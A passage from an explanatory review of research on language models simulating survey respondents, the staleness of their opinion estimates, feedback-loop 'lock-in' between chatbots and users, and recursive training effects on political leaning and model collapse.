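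The close match for the past year is also partly due to tuning. Anesti and colleagues chose the amount of randomness in the model's answers to fit the previous survey wave, and with no randomness the average was 10.8 percent. Individual answers hardly matched, with correlations of at most 0.07 between real people and their simulated counterparts.

Without being told any prices, GPT models gave inflation answers that were about 3 percentage points higher for each year later they were released. The rise appeared even among models with the same stated cutoff, and the researchers suspect that training on users' feedback exposed them to news of the inflation surge. British inflation soon fell again, so such a model could then overstate inflation instead of understating it.

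Other comparisons provide weaker evidence about outdated opinion because the simulations were inaccurate to begin with. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had seven models simulate answers to an annual survey of computer security staff for eight years between 2017 and 2025. The simulated answers stayed much the same from year to year while the real ones changed. The match was poor in every year and did not get worse after the models' training cutoffs, so outdated training data cannot be the main reason.

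Parikh and colleagues compared daily predictions from nine model configurations with five polls from the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine overestimated the share of people who viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points. Versions with internet access were not consistently better, which again suggests that access to current news is not enough to predict current opinion.

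### How many interviews a simulation is worth

All of those results come wholly or partly from older models. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training. They count a simulation as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 19 and 7 percentage points.

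On 961 older questions, the same models were only as informative as 6 to 23 respondents, so there is no sign that they did worse after their cutoffs. But the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate, and covered less than six weeks. Public opinion may not have changed much in that time.

For 44 of the questions, a pollster had asked the same question a few days or weeks earlier. The earlier result, typically 12 days old, was as informative as a survey of 286 respondents, compared with 18 to 86 for the simulations. Averaging a simulation with the earlier result improved the estimate by at most 1 percent. But when the earlier result was included in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimate was as informative as a survey of 390 respondents.

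Real answers can stay useful for much longer than 12 days. *Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2024) predicted answers to the World Values Survey in China and the United States using GPT-4o, similar people's answers from the previous wave, or a weighted average of the two. On six questions not used to set the weights, the average beat GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. In China, the old answers alone beat the average on all six. Old interviews also go out of date, but researchers know when they took place and can repeat them.

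### What disappears with the interviews

Suppose 60 percent of people support a policy, and a polling company interviews 100 people and has a simulation worth 49 respondents. According to Bang and colleagues, the best way to combine the two is to count the simulated result as 49 extra people, which lowers the typical error from 4.9 to 4.0 percentage points.

Support then falls to 45 percent, but the simulation still reflects the old level. If the company still counts the simulation as 49 people, the typical error rises to about 6.4 points, worse than the 5.0 it would get from the interviews alone. However, the company has a reasonable chance of noticing the change if it compares this year's interviews with last year's, because the 15-point fall is about twice the standard error of the difference between them.

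If the company had replaced all the interviews, it would have no such chance. The simulation would give about 60 percent in both years, and the company would report that opinion was stable. Simulating a million people would only make the figure look more precise. A second model would be a poor check because the models' errors are so similar. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests missed by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

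*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used GPT-3.5's answers to 33 questions from a large American election survey in 2020. When the analysis treated these as answers from real people, the confidence intervals contained the true average for only 3 percent of the questions. The delivery company's interval did about as badly, but GPT-3.5's answers were probably biased rather than out of date, since its training data extended beyond 2020. The paper proposes estimating the bias from the 2016 survey, where both real and simulated answers exist. This requires the 2016 interviews and works if the simulation's errors in 2020 resemble those in 2016.

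Simulation is more reliable when it fills gaps between real surveys. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on the General Social Survey, which has measured American opinion since the 1970s, to estimate answers for years when the survey left out a question. The model was much less successful with questions that had never been in the survey.

Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, told GPT-4.1 to answer as Americans would have at various past dates. Their simulation reproduced a pattern from ten real survey waves between 2018 and 2023, in which new information changes people's inflation expectations less when inflation is high. They then extended the simulation back to 1990. When they asked about the attacks of 11 September 2001, no simulated respondent showed knowledge of them in August 2001, and all did in October. This test shows that the model can answer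 as a person from the past would, but its training data cover all these periods. The model would have no such data if it were told to answer as of next year.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that if people publish simulated answers as human data and later models train on them, comparing a model with "human" answers will no longer reveal its errors. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

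### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots could affect opinion more directly, because people use them to form their views and developers train them on users' messages and ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback loop can make a whole population confident in a false belief, which then becomes hard to correct.

Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, who all want to estimate the same unknown number. At every step:

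1. Each user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and averages it with all their earlier ones.
2. Each user combines this private average with the chatbot's latest estimate. The more confident estimate gets more weight, but the user first multiplies the chatbot's confidence by λ₂, which represents trust in the chatbot.
3. The chatbot combines the users' latest estimates in the same way, multiplying each user's confidence by λ₁. This represents how strongly it learns from them.

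Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of the variance. Adding the precisions of several sources is correct if the sources are independent, but these are not. The chatbot's estimate already includes the user's earlier beliefs, so the user counts the same measurements twice and then passes the result back to the chatbot.

The growth of this error is easy to follow. The chatbot receives a fraction λ₁ of the confidence of each of the N − 1 users, and each user takes back a fraction λ₂ of the total. After one round trip,

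confidence now = new evidence + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × confidence before.

If the factor (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the repeated part fades and everyone converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated part grows exponentially, while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. At 1.1, 100 round trips multiply the weight of users' initial confidence almost 14,000-fold, so chance errors in the first few measurements decide the outcome. Qiu and colleagues proved that a group with a factor above 1 fails to converge to the truth. In 15 simulated runs with a factor of 1.1, every group settled on a wrong number.

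Lock-in requires both feedback and excessive trust. If the chatbot learns nothing from its users, λ₁ is zero and there is no feedback loop, however much they trust it. If it does learn from them, even trust that seems low can be excessive. With 100 users, lock-in requires only that each side give the other slightly more than a tenth of the weight the other claims.

The true number never changes in this model, but the result suggests what would happen if it did. Above the threshold, the oldest evidence gets the most weight, which is the opposite of discounting data by age, so a group that had settled on an answer would hardly respond to new measurements. Below the threshold, users would still lag behind the change, because each averages all past measurements equally, like the delivery company that keeps all its data.

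How easily real chatbots could cross the threshold depends on what λ₁ means in practice. If the chatbot added up everyone's confidence, then with a million users, a trust of one thousandth in each direction would be enough. If its training averages users' views instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1). The factor is then λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the chatbot more than its own stated confidence warrants. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data work against lock-in.

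### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they all consulted. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the people revised their views. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not retire. Opinions started divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

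The design makes agreement likely. The instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority and described it as an expert, although its only information came from them. One small language model also played every part. The simulation shows that repeatedly summarising opinions can push a group to an extreme instead of to the middle. It doesn't test whether the group would ignore a change in the world, because it included no new evidence, which Qiu and colleagues list as something to add.

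### Changes in real conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number on that branch, diversity is

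1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5 percent of the total.

If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Diversity should also start to fall faster when the website switches to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches in the data. For the last switch, to an updated GPT-3.5, four of the five alternative measures showed no statistically clear drop.

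A further analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for each person's identity, language and time of use. All six measures fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. One was in topic variety, where the drop per update was about a seventh of the variation that the controls left unexplained.

Even a clear loss of diversity would not show that anyone's beliefs had become false or outdated, because the measure records which subjects people mention. Two users who argue opposite sides of abortion count as similar, and a user who moves from one side to the other may not affect the measure. Diversity can also fall when people learn something new, for example if everyone starts asking about the same election.

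The cause of the drops is also uncertain. An update may attract different users or encourage existing ones to bring different tasks. Controlling for user identity accounts for the first possibility but not the second. The new version also differs from the old one in its abilities, its style and the requests it refuses, so conversations may change for reasons other than what it learned from people. The analysis of the switches assumes that everything else changes smoothly around those dates. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occur and describe the evidence as only partial support for their hypothesis.

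They suggest an experiment in which a browser extension alters chatbots' replies for randomly chosen people. To test for outdated beliefs, researchers could ask participants about a fact that changes during the study. One group would use a chatbot that keeps training on its users' messages, and the other would use one that does not. If lock-in occurs, the first group should be slower to accept the new fact. But that group could also accept it faster, since users may tell the chatbot about events after its cutoff, as may have happened with British inflation.

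### Political views in repeated training

The lock-in model assumes that a loop strengthens whatever the group already believes. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found that repeated training can also weaken or reverse a political leaning. They trained small language models on tweets by American senators, had the models write new tweets, and trained the next models on a mixture of human and generated tweets. They used five versions of the human data, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing.

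When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the generated ones became more moderate over the rounds. A moderate lean to the left grew stronger, and a moderate lean to the right turned into a lean to the left. This pattern would result if every chain drifted towards the same point, somewhat left of centre. One possible reason is that each round started with a fresh copy of an existing model, which may have had its own political leaning. In that case, the loop gradually replaces the senators' old views with views that may not match either side's at any date.

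The severity of model collapse, usually seen as a loss of variety and quality under repeated training, also depends on the type of human text. Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of texts from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. Losses tended to be larger for texts with a more varied vocabulary and smaller for high-quality texts and those with a wider range of meanings. When they trained models on all three sources together, the properties of one source rarely affected what the models wrote in the style of another. A chatbot's imitation of Reddit discussions could therefore deteriorate while its encyclopaedia articles stayed sound.

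These models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and nobody read the generated tweets, so they could not change anyone's mind. The human tweets came from the same collection in every round, so the experiment could not measure how quickly the models' output would change if the senators' views did.
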